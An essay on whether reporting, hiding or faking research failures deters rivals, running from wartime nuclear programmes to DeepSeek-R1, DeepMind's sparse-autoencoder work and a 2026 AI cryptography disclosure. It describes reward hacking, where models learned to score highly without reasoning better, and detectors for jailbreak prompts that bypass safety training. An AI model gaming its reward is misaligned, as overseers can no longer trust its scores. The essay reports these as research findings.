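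A German physicist had found the probable error within three months, without Fermi's figure. The army officials who reviewed the project in February 1942 knew about the boron and accepted that pure carbon probably absorbed fewer neutrons than Bothe had calculated. They still ruled out graphite because they thought it practically impossible to make carbon any purer.

Their stated reason was purity, not cost, though shortages made the problem worse. Good graphite starts from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, and German imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940. Steelmakers also badly needed coke of any kind. Heavy water also looked better in theory, because a German physicist had calculated that it would multiply neutrons ten times as well as carbon for the same amount of uranium.

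On the other hand, a former manager at Siemens, which had made Bothe's graphite, told Heisenberg after the war that the firm could have supplied a purer grade if anyone had asked. Park and colleagues suspect the manager was thinking of a process that removes other impurities but leaves the boron.

Publishing Fermi's figure would therefore probably have changed less than Weart suggests. Heisenberg had predicted almost exactly the same value in 1939, and Hanle had explained why Bothe's was higher. A published measurement might have persuaded the Germans to look harder for pure coke. But even Szilard and Fermi seriously considered other moderators until the Americans found an exceptionally pure coke in Pennsylvania. The Americans then used the highest wartime priority to take over a manufacturer's production, and their first reactor started on 2 December 1942. Germany had no such coke, and its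 army no longer wanted to pay for research that would not soon affect the war.

The secrecy may also have misled allies. French physicists who favoured heavy water escaped to Britain in 1940, and the British followed them in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice.

### What Flerov noticed

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. This account comes from a short biography, Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

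Flerov had a particular reason to look because he had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. Ptak, a bookseller who blogs about the history of science, quotes a claim that the lack of any American response to this discovery helped convince the Soviets that a bomb project existed. He also suggests another reason for the silence, the Soviet Union's recent pact with Hitler.

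American physicists were known to be publishing less. Time's *Science Hush-Hushed* (1942) reported that a meeting of the American Physical Society had heard only 50 papers, instead of the usual 150 or more. The complete disappearance of one topic is more informative than a general decline like this, which could reflect many kinds of war work. Suppose journals would normally have printed 15 papers on fission in the period Flerov checked. If the number had fallen only in proportion to the papers at that meeting, about five would have remained. The chance of finding none would then be under 1 per cent, assuming that papers appear independently.

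It is hard to know how much Flerov's letter achieved. Merkulov (1944), the head of state security, wrote in a secret report, *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*, that Soviet intelligence was collecting information on uranium research abroad in 1942 and 1943. The army recalled Flerov from the front in 1943, after spies confirmed what he suspected. His letter may have added urgency, but Soviet leaders would probably have learned of the Western work without it.

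Andrew Wiles avoided this kind of attention by publishing older results while he worked on Fermat's Last Theorem. Breit's committee allowed some harmless fission papers to be published, but evidently not enough to hide the gap in the literature.

### A failure that the Americans kept to themselves

In the 1940s American physicists worked on a hydrogen bomb concept called the Super. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist spying for the Soviet Union, attended a secret conference on it in April 1946. A Soviet group under Yakov Zeldovich worked on a version called the Tube, and a detailed report from Fuchs in 1948 prompted Stalin to enlarge the effort.

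In 1950 Stanislaw Ulam and colleagues calculated that the Super would need far more of a scarce fuel than anyone had assumed, and that its reaction would probably die out anyway. Bethe (1952) told American officials in *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* that every important point of the 1946 programme had turned out to be wrong. He thought Soviet scientists who relied on Fuchs must have ended in "the same failure". In a covering letter he added that Americans could only be happy about this, since the Soviets would have wasted a lot of effort.

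Soviet scientists did waste some effort on the Tube, their version of the Super. Theorists at five institutes had worked on the problem before the decision to abandon it in December 1953, according to *The Race Accelerates*, a history by the Soviet weapons scientist Goncharov. In *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, Gorelik (2020) calls the Super being a dead end the "simplest secret" of the hydrogen bomb.

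Publicizing this dead end would have helped the rival. If the Americans had announced the failure in 1950, and the Soviets had believed them, Zeldovich's group could have stopped about three years earlier and might have found the right approach sooner. Goncharov considers dropping the Tube the pivotal event that turned Soviet theorists towards the working design, which they discovered in March and April 1954. The Americans were in the same position as the firm in Akcigit and Liu's model that hides a dead end while its rival keeps spending.

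The Soviet loss was still limited, because another group had been developing a different design, proposed by Andrei Sakharov, since 1948. The Soviets tested it successfully in August 1953. Sakharov then also caused a delay by promising a more powerful version that soon looked like a poor prospect. A government decree kept theorists working on it anyway, and officials postponed its test only in July 1955.

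Fuchs had also passed on more than a dead end. Edward Teller, who had led the American work on the Super, argued in 1952 that the eventual solution was only a slight modification of ideas from the 1946 conference. According to Gorelik, Fuchs's 1948 report contained one of those ideas, but Zeldovich didn't see its potential. In March 1949 Lavrenty Beria, who ran the Soviet nuclear project, refused to show the intelligence to the head of Sakharov's group, and relented only a year later. Soviet secrecy thus kept a useful idea from people who might have recognised it. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) therefore go too far in *The H-Bomb* when they call the secrets Fuchs knew "worse than worthless".

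How the Soviets found the solution is disputed. Hirsch and Mathews argued, before the Soviet archives opened, that fallout from the first American test in November 1952 may have revealed the secret, and Bethe agreed in an interview. The Soviet documents make this less likely. A proposal that Zeldovich and Sakharov wrote in January 1954, 14 months after the test, still lacked the crucial idea. They found it only after another American test, on 1 March 1954, convinced Soviet scientists that an effective method existed.

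That second test showed the Soviets that a working design existed. This was especially useful because they had just ruled out the Tube and had little hope of improving Sakharov's first design. They could infer that the Americans had used neither, which left one main approach to investigate. A dead end can therefore help researchers work out how someone else succeeded.

In the United States, the 1950 calculations nearly ended work on the hydrogen bomb. Bethe thought they would have led "nearly every scientist" to give up, and that only Teller's persistent belief led to the solution of 1951. If Bethe was right, one stubborn person was enough to overcome an honest, well-supported report of failure. Teller, however, thought other good physicists would have found the solution if they had tried.

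In 1954 Bethe told a security hearing that he had hoped for conclusive proof that a hydrogen bomb was impossible, which he would have considered the greatest security for the United States (Bethe, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). The Soviets could have checked such a proof without having to trust the Americans, but Ulam and his colleagues had ruled out only one design.

### False promise instead of false failure

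American intelligence also fed the Soviets false information. From 1959 Joseph Cassidy, a US Army sergeant, spent more than 20 years pretending to sell them secrets. He passed on nerve gas formulas and other military data, some genuine and some fake, to sidetrack the Soviet chemical weapons programme, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Cassidy's Run*, David Wise's book on the operation. A Pentagon committee vetted what he handed over.

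Fake data meant to sidetrack researchers has to make an unproductive direction look promising, which is the opposite of what a false dead end does. The danger is that they may find something that works. In its description of Wise's *Cassidy's Run* (2000), Penguin Random House claims that the ploy "could have spurred" Moscow to create the world's most powerful nerve gas, but this is promotional copy and presents the outcome only as a possibility. The Kirkus reviewer thought Wise worked hard to make the story more spectacular than it was. A Soviet record tracing a line of research to Cassidy's documents would be stronger evidence.

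A second operation gave the Soviets the false reports that the American biological weapons programme was continuing after 1969. Some came from Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the Americans. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) considers whether American intelligence was "a little too clever" in deceiving the Soviets.

The evidence that these reports spurred Soviet work is weak, since the expansion of the early 1970s had other strong supporters and the relevant Soviet documents are still secret. At most, the reports seem to have given people who already wanted the weapons another argument.

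Deceivers have good reasons to make a line of research look promising rather than hopeless. A false promise can waste a rival's money even if only one laboratory believes it, whereas a false dead end works only if every capable group believes it. Researchers misled by a false promise may also blame each failed experiment on their own mistakes.

A documented case of a government planting a false report of failure would test the deterrence argument much better. None of these operations is such a case, though a successful one might still be classified. The nearest is a message that Heisenberg later claimed he had tried to send. He said he wanted the Danish physicist Niels Bohr to discourage Allied scientists from working on a bomb, because German scientists were not building one.

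Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's history of the German project, argues that if the Germans had announced they had given up on a bomb, the Allies would probably have taken the message for disinformation and worked harder. The message would have been largely true by mid-1942, since the Germans had concluded that a bomb was too difficult to make during the war. Walker's central argument is that fear of a German bomb spurred the Allied effort. The Germans had no way to make the Allies believe they had given up, even if they had wanted to.

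### When a concealed or false result lasts

Concealment lasts longer when the result is expensive to check. The fission experiments of early 1939 took ingenuity and a strong radioactive source, but the groups in Paris and New York both finished theirs by mid-March. Graphite took much longer to judge. Szilard wanted four tons of it for a first measurement, and apparently no American customer had ever ordered that much. Someone who has paid for one measurement and got a discouraging result may not want to pay for a second.

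A reported dead end is also more likely to deter others if few people are able to check it. In Germany, the army relied on a measurement by Bothe and Jensen, and Hanle was the one who questioned it. By March 1942 Hanle had found a sugar that yielded almost boron-free carbon, which could have served as a standard for better measurements. But he thought these were worth making only if anyone was still considering graphite, and the army had ruled it out a few weeks earlier. If more groups had been working on graphite, one of them might have followed up his discovery in time. But having few groups is not enough if they are racing to publish, as Joliot showed in 1939.

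The mistakes that lasted longest came from sources that nobody had much reason to suspect. Bothe was a respected colleague of the people he discouraged. The Soviets got the Super from a spy, which made it look more trustworthy than anything the Americans might have volunteered. They would have received an open announcement very differently. Sakharov wrote in 1989 that Soviet leaders would have seen any American move to halt work on the hydrogen bomb as either a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and would have pressed on either way (quoted in Gorelik).

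Silence can arouse suspicion too, especially when it begins suddenly. Physicists had published freely on fission for more than a year before Breit's committee stopped them, so Flerov could tell that papers were missing. If they had kept quiet from the start, he would have had no earlier papers to compare the silence with.

The Americans could not create any of these conditions at will. They did not cause Bothe's mistake, and they learned that Fuchs was a spy only after he had passed on information about the Super. They also couldn't tell how long their advantage would last. In May 1952 Bethe wrote that nobody could predict whether or when Soviet scientists would make the discovery that had rescued the American programme; they made it almost two years later.

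## How AI researchers respond to reported failures

Bethe was glad that the Soviets had probably not learned of the American failure with the Super, because they would be wasting effort on it. AI companies also compete, but some publish their failures. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that two methods had not worked for it. Two months later, a Google DeepMind team reported that a popular method was less useful than the team had hoped.

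### DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) mainly reports a success. The company taught a language model to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. The reward depended on the final answer, which a simple rule could check, and not on how the model reached it. During training, an early version's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

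The team also described two methods it tried and dropped early in the project. One was a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution. DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and harder to judge whether a step was correct. Automatic labels could be poor, and people couldn't label enough steps by hand. The model in training also learned to get high scores without reasoning any better, a problem called reward hacking.

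The other method was Monte Carlo tree search, which helped the program AlphaGo master Go. The program explores possible continuations, uses a network to estimate how promising each one is, and spends more effort on the best. DeepSeek tried this on parts of answers. But a language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it has far more options at each point than a chess player. Ten chess moves with 35 legal options each allow about 3 × 10^15 sequences, whereas ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10^50, although most are gibberish. DeepSeek limited the search to make it manageable, but the model could then get stuck on mediocre answers. The company also struggled to train a network that could judge half-finished answers.

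DeepSeek wrote that its failures with process reward models and tree search did not show that these methods were incapable of producing good reasoning models. It said that process reward models could still help pick the best of several answers, and that tree search could improve a finished model's answers. DeepSeek itself used learned reward models for general requests, where no rule can check the answer. It restricted them to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

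It is hard to tell whether this passage made anybody stop. People may cite the paper for its training method, its test scores or the models that DeepSeek released, so a citation count mostly reflects the paper's successes. Someone would have to read the citing passages one by one, as Hardwicke and colleagues did in psychology. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, emphasizes the rule-based rewards. It describes learned preference rewards as feasible only after earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. If the same is true of rewards for individual steps, DeepSeek failed partly because it tried them too early in training, and other researchers could treat the failure as a problem to solve.

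Even a clear fall in work on process reward models after January 2025 would be ambiguous, because DeepSeek's paper reported both that the method had failed there and that a simpler one had worked. The simpler method raised the value of the best alternative in the decision rule, as antibiotics did for phage therapy.

### What Google DeepMind's team found

The second report is closer to a public verdict, because the team suggested that the whole field had invested too much in the method.

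As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers want to know which concepts these numbers stand for, but a single number usually plays a part in many. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is a pattern and each f is the strength of that pattern. Training penalizes inaccurate sums and sums that use too many patterns, so most of the f values are zero. Researchers hoped each pattern, or latent, would match a concept people can understand.

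Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the latents with, so in March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs helped with a practical task, detecting prompts in which a user wants help to cause harm. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks for bypassing a model's safety training. The team trained its detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

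The standard of comparison was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, like the output unit of a perceptron. The other detectors could use only a few SAE latents:

| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One SAE latent | Could not fit the training examples | Much worse |
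| About 20 SAE latents | Worked well | Clearly worse than the linear probe |

Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite on new prompts, because a detector that relies on a few real concepts should be less affected by accidental features of the training data. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The SAEs did help the team notice accidental differences between its harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets.

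The team found the result disheartening but not enough to change direction by itself. Other groups had reported poor results when they used SAEs to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had found that simpler methods could match SAEs at tasks such as spotting bad data. (Two of the five researchers on that paper also worked on the DeepMind report, so the two results are not fully independent.)

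Smith and colleagues gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool. They listed what might lead them to return to that research, including progress on the method's main flaws. They also explained that it is hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that will be fixed.

### Who kept working on sparse autoencoders

Researchers heard about this report. The moderators of LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read, selected it for special promotion. In the discussion there, one person who had worked on the early experiments said they had lost some confidence in interpretability generally and had moved mostly to other work.

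Others accepted the data but disputed the conclusion. Sam Marks, who had used SAEs to remove a gender bias from a classifier, argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe at this task. He thought some of the evidence counted against interpretability research as a whole rather than SAEs in particular. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision rested on several failures, and that if SAEs were so good, it shouldn't be this hard to find uses for them.

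In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and his colleagues also wrote that it was reasonable for anyone with a promising direction to continue with a more ambitious version of SAEs.

Work continued after the negative results, and two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning responded to them in opposite ways. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested the four leading SAE designs on artificial data built with known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore reproduce activations fairly well without finding the concepts behind them.

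Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that the failures mostly concern known concepts, such as harmful intent, and that SAEs are much better at discovering concepts nobody has thought to look for. They suggest uses in the social and health sciences as well as in AI safety. Psychologists who defended failed findings often argued similarly that the effect appears under other conditions. The argument for SAEs has some independent support, since the DeepMind team had itself found them useful for discovering problems in its data.

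A yearly count of SAE papers would show little about who left. Each of the two conference papers would add one to the total, although one is evidence against the method. Interpretability research may also have grown. If the field doubled while SAE papers increased by half, the SAE share would fall by a quarter. The count would also miss teams that use SAEs as a tool without writing papers about them.

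More negative results also became public. In February 2025, the first version of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* noted how few there were, while *Sanity Checks* refers to a growing number. The early reports may have made later ones easier to publish, and researchers who might have left the subject could write about its failures instead.

### What a retest costs

The DeepMind experiment is fairly easy to repeat. It used a model with 9 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, and the team had already released SAEs for it. A university group could probably run something similar, so dozens of groups can check this kind of result.

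Far fewer researchers could properly retest the failures DeepSeek reported. Its main training run lasted 10,400 steps and used 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers from a model with 671 billion parameters. Testing a process reward model would take even more computing, because researchers would have to train it and then retrain it as the main model learned to exploit it.

A cheaper test on a small model can mislead. DeepSeek disclosed in a revised version of the R1 paper that reinforcement learning had consistently failed at first, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. The models' answers grew longer and more repetitive but no more accurate. The method worked once the team switched to models with 32 billion parameters or more. A laboratory that could afford only the small models might have reported reinforcement learning, the most successful method in the paper,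 as a dead end.

Model size was not the only thing that mattered, however. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter model that specialized in mathematics. It solved 22.3 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for a conventionally trained version. The early failures involved particular small models, so a reader would have been wrong to conclude that reinforcement learning fails on all small models.

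A reported failure at the largest scale should deter other researchers more than one a student can check, because few groups can afford to test it convincingly. But DeepSeek released its finished models publicly, so other groups can start with a model that already reasons well and avoid much of the original cost.

### How long a verdict lasts

Reported failures in AI often depend on how good the models were at the time, and models improve quickly. DeepSeek overturned its own first result within a single project, whereas neural network researchers waited well over a decade for a widely known way to train several layers.

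Some of DeepSeek's reasons should stop applying sooner than others. A stronger model should be better at judging whether a step in a proof is correct, and so reduce the need for human labels. It might also be better at judging half-finished answers, as tree search requires. But the number of possible sentences stays just as large when models improve, and a stronger model may be better at exploiting flaws in its reward. A detailed report of failure therefore also gives readers some idea of when to try again.

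Reported failures may be going out of date faster than they used to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. If a reported failure holds until models have improved by a fixed amount, one that used to hold for two years would now hold for about 13 months. This estimate is rough, because progress on well-defined tasks may not carry over to open-ended research.

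### Cheaper work and scarce testing

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, are also reducing the work researchers must do to run retests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so better agents may not account for the whole increase.

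Suppose a retest consists of ten three-hour tasks, and a person does whatever the agents fail to finish. That person would have needed about 23 hours at the agents' March success rate and 16 at the October rate, 30 per cent less, not counting time spent checking the agents' work. If the tasks are independent, the chance that the agents would finish all ten alone is still only about 0.04 per cent at the October rate, so somebody has to care enough about the old idea to supervise them.

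Research takes computing power as well as labour. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents, the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff or 30 per cent of its computing power. They seem more willing to lose colleagues than computing power, which makes sense if a shortage of chips limits how many experiments they can run.

Agents also make mistakes that people have to find. In October 2026 OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, The Rundown AI reports. It revised 14 others the same day. An agent's failure to revive an old method may also result from the agent's own mistake, which would make it weak evidence against the method. OpenAI's researchers also criticized the agents' research judgement, which matters when deciding which old failures to revisit.

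Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found a similar shortage of testing in other sciences. The more than 600 scientists they surveyed saved nearly seven hours a week on average by using AI, and spent most of that time on more research. But nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026). Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has moved to physical experiments and checking results. AI researchers can avoid most physical experiments, but they still have to ration computing power and check what their agents produce.

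Reported failures could deter researchers more when there is a long backlog of ideas to test. If a laboratory can test 20 ideas a month and has only 15, it has room to test a discredited one. If agents propose 200, an idea ranked in the bottom half because of a reported failure may never be tested. The scientists in the survey also reported a shift towards safer questions, which would leave even fewer people willing to try a discredited method.

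Publicized dead ends affect laboratories that choose the most promising idea from a long list. They have much less effect on a researcher who already believes in one idea and wants to test it. AI agents help that researcher most, because a project that once needed a team may now need one person and a computing budget.

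## The argument for hiding dangerous AI results, premise by premise

One determined researcher with a computing budget is a serious problem for a laboratory that wants to keep a dangerous AI result from spreading. The laboratory has four main policies to choose from:

- Silence. It publishes nothing about the result and does not mention that it looked.
- A result without its method. It announces what it found but not how, which is an existence signal.
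- True failures. It reports honestly which approaches in the dangerous area did not work, hoping that others will leave the whole area alone.
- A false dead end. It reports that the work failed when in fact it succeeded.

A laboratory that reports a failure, real or invented, is trying to deter others from that line of research. Saying nothing works only if nobody else has the idea or notices that something is missing. A laboratory that announces a result but withholds the method accepts that others will look for the method, usually because it wants somebody to prepare for the danger.

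### The case for withholding

Bostrom's typology includes the attention hazard. Even if the facts are already public, an adversary has to find the useful ones among thousands of others, and anyone who points them out saves the adversary that search. This is a reason to say nothing at all, since even a warning draws attention to the danger.

In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI, began keeping most of its results private by default. Its director, Nate Soares, explained that these results would be released only if someone decided to do so, usually because of a specific benefit for safety. MIRI feared that a better theoretical understanding of AI would help people build more capable systems as well as safer ones. Soares also thought that researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to ask whether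 every idea was safe to share.

In their 2020 paper *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe offered a way to decide case by case whether to publish. They ask how much publication would help attackers, which depends on whether the attackers would have learned the same thing anyway and whether they could use it. They also ask how much it would help defenders, which depends on whether a good defence exists and how hard it is to spread. In computer security, publishing a flaw often favours defenders, because the software's maker can write a patch and send it to everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers not to assume the same of AI, where, for example, no patch can stop people from believing a convincing fake voice.

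Companies can also withhold results for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and was holding back some strategic work on generative AI for six months, largely to protect its competitive position. Such delays can help a laboratory hide a dangerous result, because one more missing paper attracts little attention, unlike the sudden gap that Flerov noticed. But researchers build careers on publications, and the newspaper reported that the restrictions had contributed to some departures.

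MIRI, Shevlane and Dafoe all discussed whether to release true results. None of them suggested reporting a failure that did not happen, and if anyone has seriously proposed this for AI, the proposal is not well known.

### How long silence lasts

Hiding a dangerous result gives groups already working on the idea no reason to stop, so they carry on. The secret lasts until one of them succeeds and announces it, or someone leaks the result.

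The cryptography discoveries of late 2026 give a rough idea of how quickly another group can catch up. According to New York Times sources cited in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic had known since at least October about a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the world's web browsing and messaging. The sources said OpenAI replicated the finding in November. The companies say they found their weaknesses separately. If so, the second laboratory was probably only weeks or months behind the first. If OpenAI had instead heard a rumour, as it had before its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, the secret had already begun to leak.

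This is only one pair of laboratories, and they were unusually well matched, since both were testing powerful unreleased models on the same kind of problem. A weaker group would presumably take longer. The blogger Wang (2026) guesses in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that a Chinese model would find any such result within "months to a year".

Wang also suspects that the US National Security Agency (NSA) kept this weakness secret for more than a decade. If so, the secrecy worked until AI made the weakness easy to rediscover. The evidence is circumstantial. In 2015 the agency dropped P-256, a popular elliptic curve, from its list of algorithms approved for secret information, and told suppliers not to spend much on moving to elliptic curves. But the NSA said at the time that it was responding to progress in quantum computing, and the British official who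 confirmed the discovery in 2026 called it new.

Staff may also leak the secret. Suppose each person who knows it has an independent 1 per cent chance of giving it away in a given year. The chance that it stays secret for the year is 82 per cent if 20 people know it and 13 per cent if 200 do.

People can also give away a secret while trying to protect it. On 30 November 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a passage that names several of the fields Chen warned about, including discrete logarithms, the type of problem on which elliptic-curve cryptography relies. The leaked instruction to avoid these topics thus gave outsiders a list of topics to investigate.

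The title of a separate Anthropic paper also leaked. According to the timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on the paper, posted a hash of its title on 29 November. A hash is a string of characters computed from a text. Nobody can directly recover the text from it, but anyone can hash a guess and check whether the two hashes match. Hoskinson had not added random characters to the title before hashing it, which would have made guessing impractical. Somebody worked out the title by the next morning, about 11 hours before Anthropic published the paper.

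Until someone leaks the results, outsiders have to guess what silence means, and they disagree. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain the laboratories were withholding cryptographic discoveries. Three days later, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) gave a reason to suspect they weren't. Aaronson was right, but someone who wanted to believe that nothing was wrong could have found an expert who agreed.

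Rumours also make it harder to hide a result. On 4 December Martin Shkreli, a former drug company executive, claimed that there was a proof that ordinary computers could efficiently do everything quantum computers can, which would be disastrous for much of today's cryptography. Chen flatly denied it. But if a company denies false rumours, people may take its refusal to comment on a true one as confirmation. To avoid this, it has to refuse to comment on every rumour, including the absurd ones, or lie about the true ones.

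### What the cryptography announcement gave away

The American agencies and the laboratories announced the result but withheld the method, which gave other capable groups a reason to look for it.

The strength of that reason depends on what they can infer. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a user has a secret number and a matching public point on a curve. The point is easy to calculate from the number, but recovering the number from the point should be practically impossible. For a 256-bit curve such as P-256, the best published general attack takes about 2^128 steps, and for the larger P-384 it takes about 2^192.

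Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reported on 2 December that the NSA named neither the AI companies nor the algorithms at risk. But the agency told operators to look for algorithms outside its approved lists, including elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. It also accepted P-384 and RSA, an older system that doesn't use elliptic curves, as stopgaps.

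The same day, the cryptography engineer Valsorda concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Valsorda also inferred that the attack ran on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would be urgent only if someone had made great progress towards building a large quantum computer, and the agency hadn't mentioned any such progress.

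Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. The agency's earlier guidance already called for P-384 and for RSA with long keys, so it might have recommended them again whether or not anyone had found an attack. If the list was equally likely either way, it isn't evidence for or against an attack. Matishak and Martin also pointed out that the agency had not called the listed algorithms broken, and that its current rules approve none of them for national security systems.

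Hurst's caution was reasonable on 2 December, but it soon became harder to maintain. Google and Mozilla announced the next day that they were moving away from P-256. On 7 December, only five days after the official warning, the identity of the affected family of algorithms reached the press when the New York Times published its sources' account of a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography.

The method and the size of the weakness are still secret, and someone who knows only that elliptic curves are vulnerable still has a hard mathematical problem to solve. But the announcement makes a large search easier to justify, because under the decision rule, the most a group should spend on a search rises in proportion to the search's chance of success. If the announcement raised a hostile government's estimate of that chance from 5 to 50 per cent, the government could justify spending ten times as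 much.

Part of this was unavoidable. Defenders need to know which algorithms to replace first, and attackers can read the same list.

### What it bought, and what it cost to maintain

The main benefit was speed. Anthropic announced that it and OpenAI now plan to replace their own vulnerable systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Britain's target for its highest-priority systems is still the end of 2030, but Ollie Whitehouse of the National Cyber Security Centre used the discovery to tell organizations that the deadlines "aren't optional". He said that about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The warning therefore matters most for the rest, which includes traffic from equipment that its owners can't easily update.

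Replacing vulnerable encryption earlier helps even if attackers are years away from using the weakness. The NSA says that adversaries already record encrypted messages to read them later. If an organization switches in 2027 instead of 2030, anyone who learns the method in 2032 won't be able to use it on the messages sent in those three years.

Some defenders were unhappy with how little they had learned. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that the agency responsible for civilian cryptography standards had issued only one statement, which named no algorithms. Soghoian understood that the experts who knew the details had agreed to keep them secret and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke. Everybody else had to work from "breadcrumbs". Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, thought responsible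 communication sometimes means waiting. Hurst thought organizations didn't need to know exactly what was broken, because they should move to the new standards either way. That seems right for most organizations, but anyone who had to choose a stopgap in the meantime needed to know more.

Keeping the method secret has also meant pausing research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government and the laboratories began private discussions in the summer, and that officials asked the laboratories to pause the work, partly because they feared that China might steal it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused it, according to the Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story from 7 December. The NSA was also considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see important findings first.

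This pause seems to have affected stronger groups than a report of failure usually does. Reported failures tend to discourage the weaker groups and leave the strongest at work, but the NSA made its request directly to three of the groups most likely to succeed. They stopped because a government asked them to, without losing confidence in the research. Groups in other countries received no such request.

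It also stopped people who were looking for weaknesses in order to fix them. Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on this research could leave consumers, businesses and the government itself more exposed. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The upkeep premise is therefore in doubt even in this case, where the government helped and the announcement revealed only part of the secret. A pause of a few months while defenders replace the weakest systems may well be worthwhile, but a permanent one would need a much stronger justification.

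### Publicizing true failures

An honest report of failure is easier to maintain than a secret, because anyone who checks it will get the same result. Such a report can still speed up a dangerous discovery.

Suppose there are ten possible approaches to a dangerous capability, each with a 2 per cent chance of being the one that works, which leaves an 80 per cent chance that none does. A laboratory tries six and reports that they all failed. The chance that one of the ten works falls from 20 to about 9 per cent, which may persuade some groups to abandon the research. But the chance for each of the four remaining approaches rises from 2 to about 2.3 per cent.

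Rivals who keep looking also have fewer approaches left to test. If one of the ten works and they test one every two months in random order, they will need 11 months on average to find it. If six have already been ruled out, they will need only five. American officials could have given Soviet physicists similar help in 1950 by announcing that the Super had failed.

The result changes if the six failures have a common cause that probably also affects the other four approaches. Explaining that cause could discourage people from trying any of those four. So publicizing true failures deters people most when the whole area is probably hopeless, which is also when there is least to fear from the research.

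A vague report avoids guiding rivals but does little to deter them. The drug companies in Krieger's study responded mainly to failures that closely resembled their own projects. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the main research programme it had begun in 2017, much of which it had kept private, had largely failed. Other researchers learned that a small group of capable people had been disappointed, but not which ideas to avoid.

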